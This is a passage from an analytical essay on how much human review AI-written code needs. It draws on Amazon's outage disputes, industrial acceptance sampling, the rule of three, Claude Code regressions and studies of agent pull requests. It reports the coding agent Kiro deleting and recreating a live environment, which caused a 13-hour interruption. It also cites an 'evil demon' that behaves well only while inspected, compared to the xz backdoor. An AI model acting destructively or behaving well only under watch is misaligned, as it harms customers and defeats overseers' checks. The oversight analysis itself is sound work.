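This treatment could affect many strangers. An older study by Pinto and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found that casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but made only 1.7% of the commits, so most of them had little record for a reviewer to consult. In an analysis of 294 projects that Rahman and colleagues also cite, Afroz and colleagues estimated that the share of one-time contributors' changes that projects merged was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Projects may be rejecting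 more bad changes, turning away more good strangers, or both.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

A company knows its employees, so it can set rules according to their experience. Amazon reportedly did so in March 2026 for engineers who use AI, as first reported in the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. That month Amazon's website and shopping app had gone down for nearly six hours, leaving customers unable to complete purchases or see prices. A briefing note for an internal meeting described a "trend of incidents" over recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to the newspaper, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

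Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. The company told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). It also said that the recent outages were separate and unrelated, that only one involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code.

In the one incident that did involve AI, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon described the cause as "unrelated to AI", because its systems had allowed an engineer's error to do more damage than it should have. But the AI tool's advice and the design of Amazon's systems could both have contributed. Amazon didn't say in its statement which outage this was. It had blamed the six-hour one on an erroneous "software code deployment". That explains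 how the fault reached customers, but not how it got into the code.

Other reporting casts doubt on whether Amazon's account is complete. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, counts four high-severity incidents in one week. The Financial Times saw two versions of the meeting document, and the later one omitted the reference to AI-assisted changes. In internal documents obtained by CNBC, Treadwell acknowledged that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for generative AI. He also promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes temporarily tighter controls on roughly 335 systems that directly affect customers, including ordering and payments.

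The outages are undisputed, and Amazon itself says one of them followed bad advice from an AI tool. AI-assisted changes may have contributed to others over the preceding months, as the briefing note suggested, but the published accounts don't confirm this or show whether the sign-off rule ever took effect. Treadwell may have proposed the rule without Amazon putting it into force, in which case the report and the denial would both be partly right.

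Even as a proposal, the rule shows one way to adapt an old practice, by varying scrutiny with the person using the AI. A junior engineer's code has always needed more checking, and an agent doesn't give that engineer the local knowledge to notice when its answer is wrong. A senior colleague might know, for example, that the wiki page is years out of date. Under this rule, trust depends on the engineer's record, which doesn't start again when a new model comes out.

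But the rule assumes that a senior engineer supervising an agent catches most of its mistakes. Mockus and Weiss found that experienced programmers caused fewer failures when they wrote changes themselves. If a senior engineer lets an agent write the code and only skims it, their experience does much less to prevent failures. The rule would require no extra check of that change, but would send a junior engineer's change to a second person even if the junior had read it carefully.

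The sign-off rule would also take up senior engineers' time. Agents allow junior engineers to produce more changes, and a smaller group of senior engineers would have to review each one, at a company that had cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January. If nearly everyone uses agents, a rule for "AI-assisted" changes covers almost everything junior engineers write, and senior engineers would be tempted to approve changes without reading them. Because the rule applies to changes, it may also not cover an engineer who asks an AI tool for advice and then acts on it by hand, which seems close to what happened in the incident Amazon described.

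An earlier incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, suggests a different place to put the check. In December 2025, according to the Financial Times, engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a service that customers use to calculate their costs. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran, interrupting it for 13 hours. A senior AWS employee called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable", in a quotation repeated by GeekWire, and said engineers had let the agent work without human intervention.

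Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and said this can happen with any developer tool. It said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and it denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS. It added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems, the ones customers are using.

That requirement concerns what someone can do to a live system, regardless of their seniority or whether they use AI. It is closer to approval rules set by risk than to the sign-off rule. A senior engineer can give an agent enough access to delete a live service as easily as a junior engineer can. A second person who checks that access beforehand doesn't have to predict what the agent will do with it.

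## How far a clean record justifies lighter inspection

Manufacturers were deciding how far to trust a good record long before anyone wrote code with AI. A factory that buys bolts by the thousand can't measure every one, so it measures a few from each delivery, and how many depends on the quality of the supplier's earlier deliveries. This practice, called acceptance sampling, has exact rules for when to start and stop lighter inspection based on the quality of deliveries. The same mathematics gives a rough estimate of how much a clean record justifies lighter inspection of AI-written code, provided the AI behaves enough like a bolt supplier.

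### How a supplier earns reduced inspection

The best-known rules come from MIL-STD-105, a US military standard. Under its 1989 edition, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes*, an inspector draws a random sample from each lot, or batch, and counts the defective items. If there are too many, the whole lot fails. The buyer chooses an acceptable quality level, which is the highest average defect rate it considers satisfactory over a long series of lots. Tables then give the sample size and the number of defective items allowed in the sample.

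Every supplier starts on normal inspection. Tightened inspection makes it harder for a lot to pass, and reduced inspection uses smaller samples. The inspector switches between them under these conditions:

| From | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Tightened | Two lots fail out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened | Normal | Five lots in a row pass |
| Normal | Reduced | At least the last ten lots all passed under normal inspection, their samples together held no more defective items than a set limit, production is steady, and reduced inspection is desirable |
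| Reduced | Normal | One lot fails or only narrowly passes, production becomes irregular or delayed, or other conditions call for it |
| Tightened | No acceptance | Five lots in total fail under tightened inspection |

After that last step the supplier has to correct the problem, and then starts again on tightened inspection.

A supplier may need more than ten good lots in a row to earn reduced inspection, and it loses it after one bad lot. Only a lot's first inspection counts toward these decisions, so a lot that fails still counts as a failure after the supplier repairs and resubmits it. A team that keeps a similar record for a coding agent should therefore count a change as faulty if a reader had to send it back, even if the merged version was fine.

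The military later withdrew the standard, but its rules survive in an American civilian standard and in the international standard ISO 2859-1 (Vandenbemden, 2026, *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*). A chart in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* shows the same thresholds for tightening inspection, relaxing it again and stopping it altogether. The main difference is how a supplier earns reduced inspection. An amendment (ISO, 2011) requires a running score of at least 30 or, with the approval of whoever is in charge, ten accepted lots in a row.

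The current edition of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) adds skip-lot inspection, in which the inspector skips some lots entirely. This is the closest industrial equivalent of leaving a pull request unread. Both the producer and the product have to qualify for it, and the inspector selects the lots to skip at random.

These rules also have a purpose that doesn't carry over well to AI. The previous edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999), is meant to keep suppliers careful through the "economic and psychological pressure" of having lots refused. A coding agent has no reputation to protect, so inspection can only measure the quality of its code and remove faults. But refusals might still put pressure on the engineer who assigned the task or the company that sells the agent.

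### Dodge's plan for a continuous line

Code usually arrives one change at a time, so a lot is an awkward unit for it. In 1943 Harold Dodge, a pioneer of statistical quality control, published a plan for factories whose products come off the line one after another. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes it in two steps:

1. Inspect every item until *i* items in a row are good.
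2. From then on, inspect only a fraction *f* of the items, chosen without bias. As soon as one of them is defective, go back to step 1.

This is close to how a careful team might treat a new colleague. If each item has the same probability *p* of being defective, the share of items that the inspector examines in the long run is

F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i).

Suppose an inspector requires 50 good items in a row and then examines one in ten. The inspector examines about 16% of all items when 1% are defective, and 59% when 5% are defective. When 10% are defective, the share is 96%, because the inspector almost never gets through 50 items without finding a defective one. The inspector doesn't need to know the defect rate in advance. In this example the worst result comes when about 4% of items are defective, a rate low enough to allow some sampling but high enough for the missed defects to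 matter. Even then, if the inspector recognises and replaces every defective item they examine, only about 2.2% of the items that leave the factory are defective. Dodge designed the plan to guarantee a limit of this kind.

But the guarantee depends on the process being in statistical control. *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (Derman, Johns and Lieberman) defines this as every item having the same probability of being defective, independently of the others. *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* (Lieberman, 1953) proves that the plan still guarantees a limit without this assumption, but with the same numbers as before, the limit rises from 2.2% to 15%.

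The higher figure assumes what Hryniewicz, following an earlier paper by White, calls an "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector. The demon makes 50 good items while the inspector is examining everything, then only bad ones until the inspector, now examining one in ten, catches one. That takes ten items on average, so nine bad items out of every 60 get through. Critics consider this hardly realistic for a factory, but Jia Tan did something similar to xz, contributing good patches while Collin was checking them and adding a backdoor once he had stopped.

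### What a run of clean changes proves

Dodge's inspector keeps sampling as long as production lasts. A team that wants to read less code needs to know how well a run of clean changes predicts whether the next one will be clean.

Suppose that every change an author submits has the same probability *p* of containing a serious fault, whatever happened in the others. The probability that *n* changes in a row are all clean is then (1 − p)^n. If *p* were large, a long clean run would be very unlikely. The usual upper bound, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* at which a clean run of that length would still happen 5% of the time:

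(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So n × p is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, the upper bound on the fault rate after 300 clean changes in a row is about 1%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from new operations, and advised using it for more than 30 cases. A surgeon with 30 operations and no complications can only rule out a complication rate above about 10%.

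People often mistake the bound, which is pessimistic, for an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new dye for X-ray images that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, 12 times the known rate for the old dye, but nobody would normally conclude that the new dye is 12 times as dangerous. Winkler and colleagues started from the belief that it was probably about as safe as the old one, and estimated the risk at 0.022%.

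Smith's daughter tested positive in a newborn screening programme that had already tested about 13,000 babies for certain rare disorders without a single positive result. Using the rule-of-three bound as the rate of false alarms gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while using a best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%. The bound seemed cautious, but it understated the chance of a serious illness.

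*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives an estimate for an observer who starts out completely ignorant. After *n* successes in *n* attempts, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 300 clean changes, the next one has about a 0.33% chance of being faulty, a third of the upper bound. Complete ignorance is an odd place to start, because it assumes an author is as likely to get almost everything wrong as almost everything right. A team that knows how an agent usually performs on similar work can start with a better guess.

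### When reading a change pays

A fault rate alone doesn't determine whether to read a change, because a 1% chance of a misaligned button is different from a 1% chance of charging every customer twice. The decision needs four quantities: the fault rate *p*, the share *d* of faults that a reader would catch, the loss *L* if a fault gets through, and the cost *c* of reading the change. Reading prevents an average loss of p × d × L, so it pays when

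p × d × L > c.

The rule adapts one from W. Edwards Deming, a statistician known for his work on quality in manufacturing. Deming divided the cost of inspecting one piece by the cost of accepting a defective one (Baudin, 2017). If the share of defective pieces is above that ratio, the factory should inspect every piece. Otherwise, it should inspect none.

Deming's rule needs changes for code. According to SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material*, it assumes that the factory tests its finished product and that a defective part always makes the product fail that test. The loss is then mostly the cost of a repair in the factory. Software has no final test that reliably exposes every fault, so *L* has to include the harm to users. Deming's ratio also assumes that inspection works. The rule for code includes *d* because inspection can fail, as it did in Yee's voting experiment, where the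 reviewers missed the hard bug after hours of reading.

Suppose, for illustration, that reading a change costs $50 of a programmer's time and catches half of the serious faults. If 10% of a newcomer's changes contain a serious fault, reading one is worth the money when a fault would cost more than $50 / (0.10 × 0.5), or $1,000. For an author with 300 clean changes and a fault rate of at most 1%, that threshold rises to at least $10,000. If a fault would cost $500,000, a team could justify not reading only if the fault rate were below 0.02%. By the rule of three, establishing that rate takes about 15,000 clean changes in a row.

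| Clean changes in a row | Upper bound on fault rate | Reading pays above | Estimate from ignorance | Reading pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | $1,000 | 3.1% | $3,200 |
| 300 | 1% | $10,000 | 0.33% | $30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $100,000 | 0.033% | $300,000 |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | $500,000 | 0.0067% | $1.5 million |

The choice between the estimate and the bound makes a threefold difference. Winkler and colleagues would favour the estimate, because the rule weighs average losses and a deliberately pessimistic fault rate makes readers spend time on changes that don't need it. Even with the estimate, a $500,000 loss would require about 5,000 clean changes. A team that fears one ruinous loss more than many small ones may still prefer the bound.

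Suppose skimming costs $10 and catches 20% of faults. For the author with a 1% fault rate, it is then worth doing if a fault would cost more than $5,000. Careful reading costs $40 more and catches another 30% of faults, so the extra effort is worthwhile only if a fault would cost more than about $13,300. But if the author's mistakes look right at a glance, as Spinellis expects of AI-written code, skimming might catch only 5% of them. It would then be worthwhile only above $20,000, where careful reading is already the better choice.

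The rule leaves out the other benefits of reading, such as teaching colleagues how the system works. A team that values these benefits can subtract them from the burden of reading. It also needs to estimate that burden realistically, because when agents submit more changes than anyone can read, an hour spent on one change is unavailable for another that might need it more.

### Faults that nobody looks for

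The worked example assumes that 300 clean changes really were clean. If the only evidence is that a reader who catches half of all faults found none, the rule of three limits the rate at which that reader finds faults to 1%, but the actual fault rate could be as high as 2%. Reading the next change is then worthwhile if a fault would cost more than $5,000, instead of $10,000. Months of use can partly make up for this by exposing faults the reader missed, though mostly the kind that users notice and report.

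The record becomes even weaker evidence once the team stops reading, because unread changes count as clean only because nobody has found anything wrong with them. Willison's worry about trusting a model at the wrong moment applies here, since 3,000 unread changes without a complaint can feel like a much better record than 300 that somebody checked.

Dodge's solution was to keep inspecting a fraction of the items. For code, someone regularly picks some changes at random and reads them as carefully as if the author were new. If reviewers choose the changes themselves, they will tend to pick ones that look suspicious, and the results won't show how often the others are faulty. In the example, auditing one change in ten costs $5 per change when averaged over all changes, a tenth of the cost of reading everything.

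Deming would have objected to reading one change in ten. Baudin notes that Deming denounced acceptance sampling as a waste of money that guaranteed some customers would get defective products. Under his all-or-none rule, if reading one change is worthwhile, so is reading every similar change. The rule holds if the team knows the fault rate and the rate stays the same. An audit is useful because the team doesn't know whether the rate has changed. The faults an audit removes may not justify the effort, but without it the team can't keep its estimate of *p* up to date.

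Audits find problems slowly, however. If a team audits one change in ten and its readers catch half of the faults they see, each faulty change has a one-in-twenty chance of being caught. On average, 19 faulty changes get through before an audit catches one. This average doesn't depend on how often the author makes mistakes, though a worse author will reach 19 sooner. A team can tolerate 19 misaligned buttons but probably not 19 faults in its payment system, so it should audit a larger share of changes where the possible loss is greater.

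Teams also need to decide what to do when an audit finds a fault. Dodge's original plan returns to inspecting everything, which Hryniewicz calls its weakest point because one unlucky item can disrupt the whole schedule. Dodge and Torrey proposed two gentler versions in 1951. One returns to full inspection only if a second defective item turns up soon after the first. The other adds an immediate check of the next four items, in case quality has suddenly collapsed. Reading an agent's next four changes after a bad one takes little effort. In 1955, Lieberman and Solomon proposed a plan with several levels of sampling, so that a longer good history earns a lower inspection rate, much as it does for a human colleague.

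### Repeated mistakes and unfamiliar tasks

The rule of three treats each change as an independent trial. A coding model can break this assumption by repeating the same mistake, as a factory machine with a worn part does. Suppose an agent writes endpoints in ten styles, and each style always comes with the same mistakes or none. A team that has seen 300 clean endpoints has then observed closer to ten trials than 300, and ten clean trials only rule out a fault rate above about 26%.

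Littlewood and Strigini found a related problem in programs that several teams had written separately to do the same job. Engineers hoped that the versions would fail at different times, so that the others could outvote a faulty one. Using several versions did improve reliability, but far less than it would have if they had failed independently. Some inputs are hard for everybody, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. Their work is from 1993 and doesn't study coding agents, but different runs of one model have even more in common than teams of people do, and a reviewing model may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code.

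A mistake that an agent repeats often is easy for inspectors to find. If an agent leaves out the same security check in 5% of its changes, a random sample of 60 changes has about a 95% chance of including at least one case (the rule of three in reverse). Once a reader recognises the mistake, the team can search for every other case and add an automatic test. Until then, the same gap may exist in dozens of places, and an attacker who finds one can try the rest. The losses then arrive together, which is harder to survive than losses from the same number of unrelated faults spread over several years.

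Differences between tasks are a problem even if the agent never repeats itself. The Department of Defense standard requires each lot to consist, as far as practicable, of a single type of product made under essentially the same conditions and at about the same time. It also applies the switching rules separately to each class of defect, so a supplier with a perfect record on paintwork can still be on tightened inspection for cracks. The current ISO standard is meant for one producer using one process, and a buyer with two producers has to apply it to each separately.

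A pull request that adds a web page and one that changes how customers log in are different products by this standard. But if a team keeps a separate record for each kind of work, each record covers fewer changes. If 300 clean changes are split equally among ten kinds of work, each record contains 30, and the upper bound goes back up to 10%, the newcomer's rate in the example. The team could pool kinds of work that seem alike, but it would have to guess which ones are. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that software engineers had no convincing measure of how similar two programs or two problems are. They had no way to tell, for example, whether building a system that lands an aircraft automatically is similar to building one that carries out the pilot's steering commands electronically.

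### New versions and silent changes

Another military standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, contains a version of Dodge's plan with extra conditions. Inspectors must return to examining every item if they find a defect, if production stops for more than three operating days, or if the items' configuration changes or production conditions become unstable. Under this rule, a new model version would also restart the count.

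Resetting the count completely may be too strict, since a new version of a good model will probably be good too. Winkler and colleagues' method lets a team take that into account. But if the count does reset, very long records are unattainable. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 on 16 April. A team that wanted 15,000 clean changes from Opus 4.6 before Opus 4.7 arrived would have had to produce and check about 300 every working day.

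A new version at least comes with an announcement. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company described how its coding agent had got worse that spring under the same model names. Users had been complaining for weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, had not changed. The causes were three changes to the software around the models:

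- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long pauses had made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April after users objected.
- On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent carried on with less and less memory of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
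- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which in combination with other changes made the agent's code worse. Anthropic removed it on 20 April, after a broader set of evaluations included one that showed a 3% drop.

A message in the program explained the lower reasoning setting, and users could change it, although most kept the default. But nobody outside Anthropic could have known about the memory bug, and Anthropic itself took more than a week to discover and confirm the cause. The faulty change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole system and a period of use by staff. The company's own use and evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. Willison's trust in Claude 4.6 may therefore come partly from weeks when the agent was not working as intended.

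The account gives no figure for how many more faults ended up in users' code, and the one measured drop was small compared with the tenfold difference between the newcomer and the proven author in the example. But it does show that users can't assume conditions are stable just because the model's name stays the same. A team can record the model, settings and program version behind each code change, but this would have helped only with the changes in conditions that the team could see.

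Random audits would probably not have detected the memory bug in time. Suppose the bug doubled an agent's fault rate from 1% to 2%, and a team audits two of its 20 daily changes and catches half of the faults in them. The team would find a fault about once in 50 working days, and the bug lasted for 15 calendar days. Audits can reveal a large or lasting decline, but a small, brief one will usually be over before they detect it. Giving the agent the same tasks every day and comparing the results is quicker, although Anthropic's evaluations of this general kind missed the problem at first. Anthropic plans to run a broader set of evaluations for every change to the agent's standing instructions and to introduce risky changes gradually, among other measures.

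### Losses too large for any record

These problems make a record weaker than its length suggests, but Littlewood and Strigini showed that a record would have limits even without them. They wrote about software whose failure can kill people, such as aircraft controls, for which the usual requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They asked whether anyone could confirm such a figure by running the software and observing no failures.

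If a program has run for some time without a failure, and the observer knows nothing else about it, one reliability model gives it only a 50% chance of running for at least as long again without failing. Testers would therefore have to observe a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years on one machine, to have an even chance of a billion more. The same reasoning applies roughly to a coding agent. If an observer with no prior knowledge of the agent sees 300 clean changes, the chance that the next 300 are all clean is about one half.

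Removing faults as they appear doesn't get around this, because the faults that show up most often are removed first, and those that remain rarely show up. In test data from a military control system, the program had to run for 22 times its estimated average time between failures to reach the first reliability level that Littlewood and Strigini list. When it had become almost four times as reliable, the total testing time was 70 times the new, longer average. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

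A good record for the author and a long test of the program together justify more confidence than either does alone, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the improvement would not be dramatic. Someone who can test a program for only a thousand hours can conclude that it has an even chance of running a million hours without failure only if they more or less believed this before testing. Similarly, for the $500,000 change, most of a team's confidence in a fault rate below 0.02% would have to come from something other than the agent's record.

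Computers have become much faster since then, so testers can simulate far more hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that this had moved the limits and denied ever having set a fixed one. But they thought the doubt then shifts to the testing equipment, particularly to whatever decides that an output is correct. That doubt is greater if the agent that wrote the code also wrote its tests.

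Most software doesn't need to be as reliable as aircraft controls. Littlewood and Strigini suggested further reducing the need for near-perfect software by designing its surroundings so that a failure does less harm. They cited British nuclear guidelines, which did not allow anyone to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. A plant that had to be safer than that also needed separate safety mechanisms.

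Osmani reaches a similar view by looking at ordinary software. He expects every industry to stop reading most of its code line by line once it has another good reason to trust it. He thinks how quickly this happens depends on how hard it is to check work that nobody has read and to undo a failure that the checks miss. Engineers can't certify a coding model once and then rely on it, as they did with older code generators, so he thinks the trust has to come from the checking around it.

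In the decision rule, cheap automatic checks on every change lower the fault rate before anyone reads the code, and a quick way to undo failures lowers the loss. The team largely controls both, whereas the agent's record grows slowly and may have to start again when the model changes. If the team can release the $500,000 change to a few customers first and withdraw it within minutes, a fault might cost $5,000. With the same $50 reading cost, the fault rate would then need to be below 2% instead of 0.02%, and about 150 clean changes would be enough instead of 15,000. Withdrawing a change can limit the damage from a broken page or a wrong discount, but it can't undo a leak of customers' private messages.

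## What studies show about AI faults and human readers

The decision rule requires a fault rate and the share of faults that a reader catches, and the examples so far have used invented values for both. Researchers can now look for real values because coding agents have opened nearly a million public pull requests, and anyone can see what happened to them. Their studies help show whether AI-written code is already less faulty than a new developer's, and what people notice when they review it.

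### Merged changes by agents and by people

Most of the evidence comes from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by five coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Three studies from 2026 use it to compare the agents' merged changes with people's.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for repairs to changes that popular projects had merged, mostly in the first half of 2025. They searched the 30 days after each merge for a fix to one of the same files. Most of those fixes did not repair the earlier change, so two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand and an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, classified the rest. One of the two researchers rechecked 60 of the repairs that the model had identified and found that 54 were real.

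In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed changes from December 2024 to July 2025 for 90 days after merging and counted reverts. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) used data up to November 2025 to estimate how often merged changes to Python projects introduced a bug, comparing 2,275 changes by agents with the same number by humans.

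| Author | Repaired within 30 days | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 5.2% | 11.4% |
| Devin | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Code | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| People | 2.3% | 11.5% |

Codex has the fewest reverts and the most repairs, so its code looks best or worst depending on the measure. Some samples are also tiny. Claude Code's 3.2%, for example, is two changes out of 63.

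The agents' repair figures cover a few more weeks than the human one. Over the months that both cover, 3.7% of agents' changes needed a repair. Within projects that had changes from both, the odds of needing a repair were about 1.6 times as high for an agent's change as for a person's, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 2.4. This is the fairest of the three comparisons because it sets agents against people working on the same software. But it counts only repairs, so it misses faults that nobody noticed within a month. In about 70% of the repairs to agents' changes, the agent that made the change also repaired it. Someone with an agent at hand may fix small faults that a busy programmer would leave alone, which would make agents' code look worse than it is.

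The revert figures are harder to interpret. Kraishan searched the history of each change's most heavily edited file for commits with revert-style messages, so some of those commits may have undone a different change to the same file. This could help explain why people's revert rate is five times their repair rate. Codex's rate is also hard to compare with people's because at least 8,000 of its 17,756 changes came from projects outside the 810 that supplied the human changes, and those projects may revert less. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) avoids using reverts as a main measure because a project may revert sound code when it changes its design.

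Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce a bug, or less likely, and that most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Together, the three studies suggest that in 2025 agents' merged changes were about as faulty as people's, perhaps somewhat more. The studies share a source of data, so they are not independent. None of them assigned the same tasks to both groups, and people may have given agents the easier work.

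### Security flaws and other warning signs

Kraishan also searched the added code for security smells, which are patterns that often signal a weakness, such as a password written into the program. Smells appeared in 2.9% of agents' changes and 4.6% of people's, mainly because agents left fewer passwords and keys in the code. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, but its typical change was 495 lines long, compared with 52 for a person's, so there was far more code that could contain a smell.

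A pattern search finds only faults with a recognisable form. It would miss an endpoint that returns a customer's orders without checking who is asking, because nothing in that code looks wrong.

Older security tests had much worse results. Pearce and colleagues, cited by Kraishan, found that about 40% of GitHub Copilot's suggestions in security-relevant situations were vulnerable. In an experiment by Perry and colleagues with 47 participants, people who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. Those tests used assistants that suggested code for a person to accept, not agents that run and test what they write. The results are mainly of historical interest, though people using newer tools may well still be overconfident.

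Projects that adopt agents still do worse on some measures of general code quality. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) reports that their code consistently became more complex and drew more warnings from programs that check for likely problems. This matters to people who read the code later, even if every change works when it is merged.

### Newcomers are missing from the comparison

None of the three comparisons separates newcomers from experienced contributors, so they don't show how agents compare with new developers. Mockus and Weiss found that an author's experience was essential for predicting failures, which suggests that newcomers do worse than the average person in these samples. If so, an agent that comes close to the average may already do better than a newcomer. This is a reasonable guess, but it relies on a study of telephone software from 2000.

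Acceptance rates look like a quick way to judge whether AI-written code can be trusted. According to *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), projects merged 71% of 33,596 agent pull requests, ranging from 43% for Copilot to 83% for Codex. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (2026) covers newcomers who took on "good first issues", small tasks that projects set aside for beginners. Projects merged 53% of these newcomers' pull requests overall and 42% in the latest year.

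Those figures don't show that agents write better code than newcomers. The projects and tasks differ, and the person who decides whether to merge an agent's change is often the one who asked for it, whereas a newcomer has to convince a stranger. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) found that characteristics of the submitter were the strongest predictors of merging for both people and agents. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and concluded that merging did not reliably reflect code quality.

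One study compares less and more experienced developers, all of whom used AI. *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that projects accepted the less experienced developers' pull requests 31% less often and took about five times as long to merge them. So the person directing the AI still seems to matter, which is the assumption behind the sign-off rule reported at Amazon. The study measured reviewers' decisions, though, and reviewers may also have been harder on people they didn't know.

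### Anthropic's statement about parity

The GitHub studies describe agents that are now old. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that in early 2025 its Claude Sonnet 3.7 could manage tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks. Today's agents probably make fewer mistakes on the same task, but people also give them larger tasks, so the fault rate per change may not have fallen as fast.

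In a more recent essay about its own work, Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic distinguishes between code that works and code that another engineer can understand and build on. It reports that many of its staff believe Claude's code was worse than human code at Anthropic by the second standard in late 2025, but had become roughly as good by the time the essay was written. The company says staff don't fully agree, although a highlighted sentence in the same essay states parity as a fact. Anthropic expected Claude's code to be better than people's within the year.

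This is expert opinion from people who read a lot of Claude's code and compare it with their colleagues' work, which is a high standard. But readable code can still be wrong, and Anthropic, which sells Claude, doesn't say how many staff disagreed or describe a test in which engineers judged code without knowing who wrote it.

As evidence of whether the code works, Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged each session, counting it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Like Willison's record of his agent, this measure counts a fault that nobody noticed as a success.

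### Faults that got past everyone

Anthropic also looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. It estimated that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of those bugs before they reached users.

All of these bugs got past whatever review and testing Anthropic had at the time, even though Anthropic calls the engineers who wrote the code among the best in the world at building such systems. The finding is good evidence that careful organisations miss serious faults and that a machine can detect some of them. It doesn't measure what share of all faults people catch, because the faults they caught never caused an incident and so weren't in the sample.

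For the same reason, Anthropic's estimate of a third is the share of faults the AI reviewer catches among those the other checks missed, not its overall success rate. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious fault and the existing checks catch half. Five then reach users, and an AI reviewer that caught a third of those would reduce the number to between three and four. In practice the benefit could be smaller, since an engineer has to believe the warning and act on it. Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms came with the correct warnings.

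Singh and colleagues' experiment with 385 developers, summarised by Rahman and colleagues, is the only one among these sources on what human readers let through. It varied the code's complexity as well as the human and AI labels. Developers accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was more complex. If that holds for whole pull requests, readers catch a smaller share of faults in the changes where faults are hardest to rule out by other means.

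### What the public record shows about review

Reviews are easier to count than the faults they catch. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (May 2026), Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues examined 33,596 agent pull requests. Of these, 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had reviews only from AI, so 84% showed no sign of human involvement.

In the same study, among projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, 69.9% of the agents' pull requests and 69.2% of the people's showed no human involvement. The high overall figure therefore seems to reflect which projects use agents, and how those projects work, more than a decision to leave AI-written code unread.

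People reviewed agents' pull requests differently from those written by people. Among pull requests in those projects that had any review, 8% of agents' were reviewed only by humans, compared with 25% of people's. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with fewer than 2% of those on people's.

A maintainer can read a change closely, find nothing wrong and merge it without commenting. Duma and colleagues had to count such changes as unreviewed, because their records look the same as those of changes nobody opened. The person who gave the agent its task may also have read the code before submitting it. Comments are poor evidence of reading too, since the study's category for human review includes short remarks such as "thanks".

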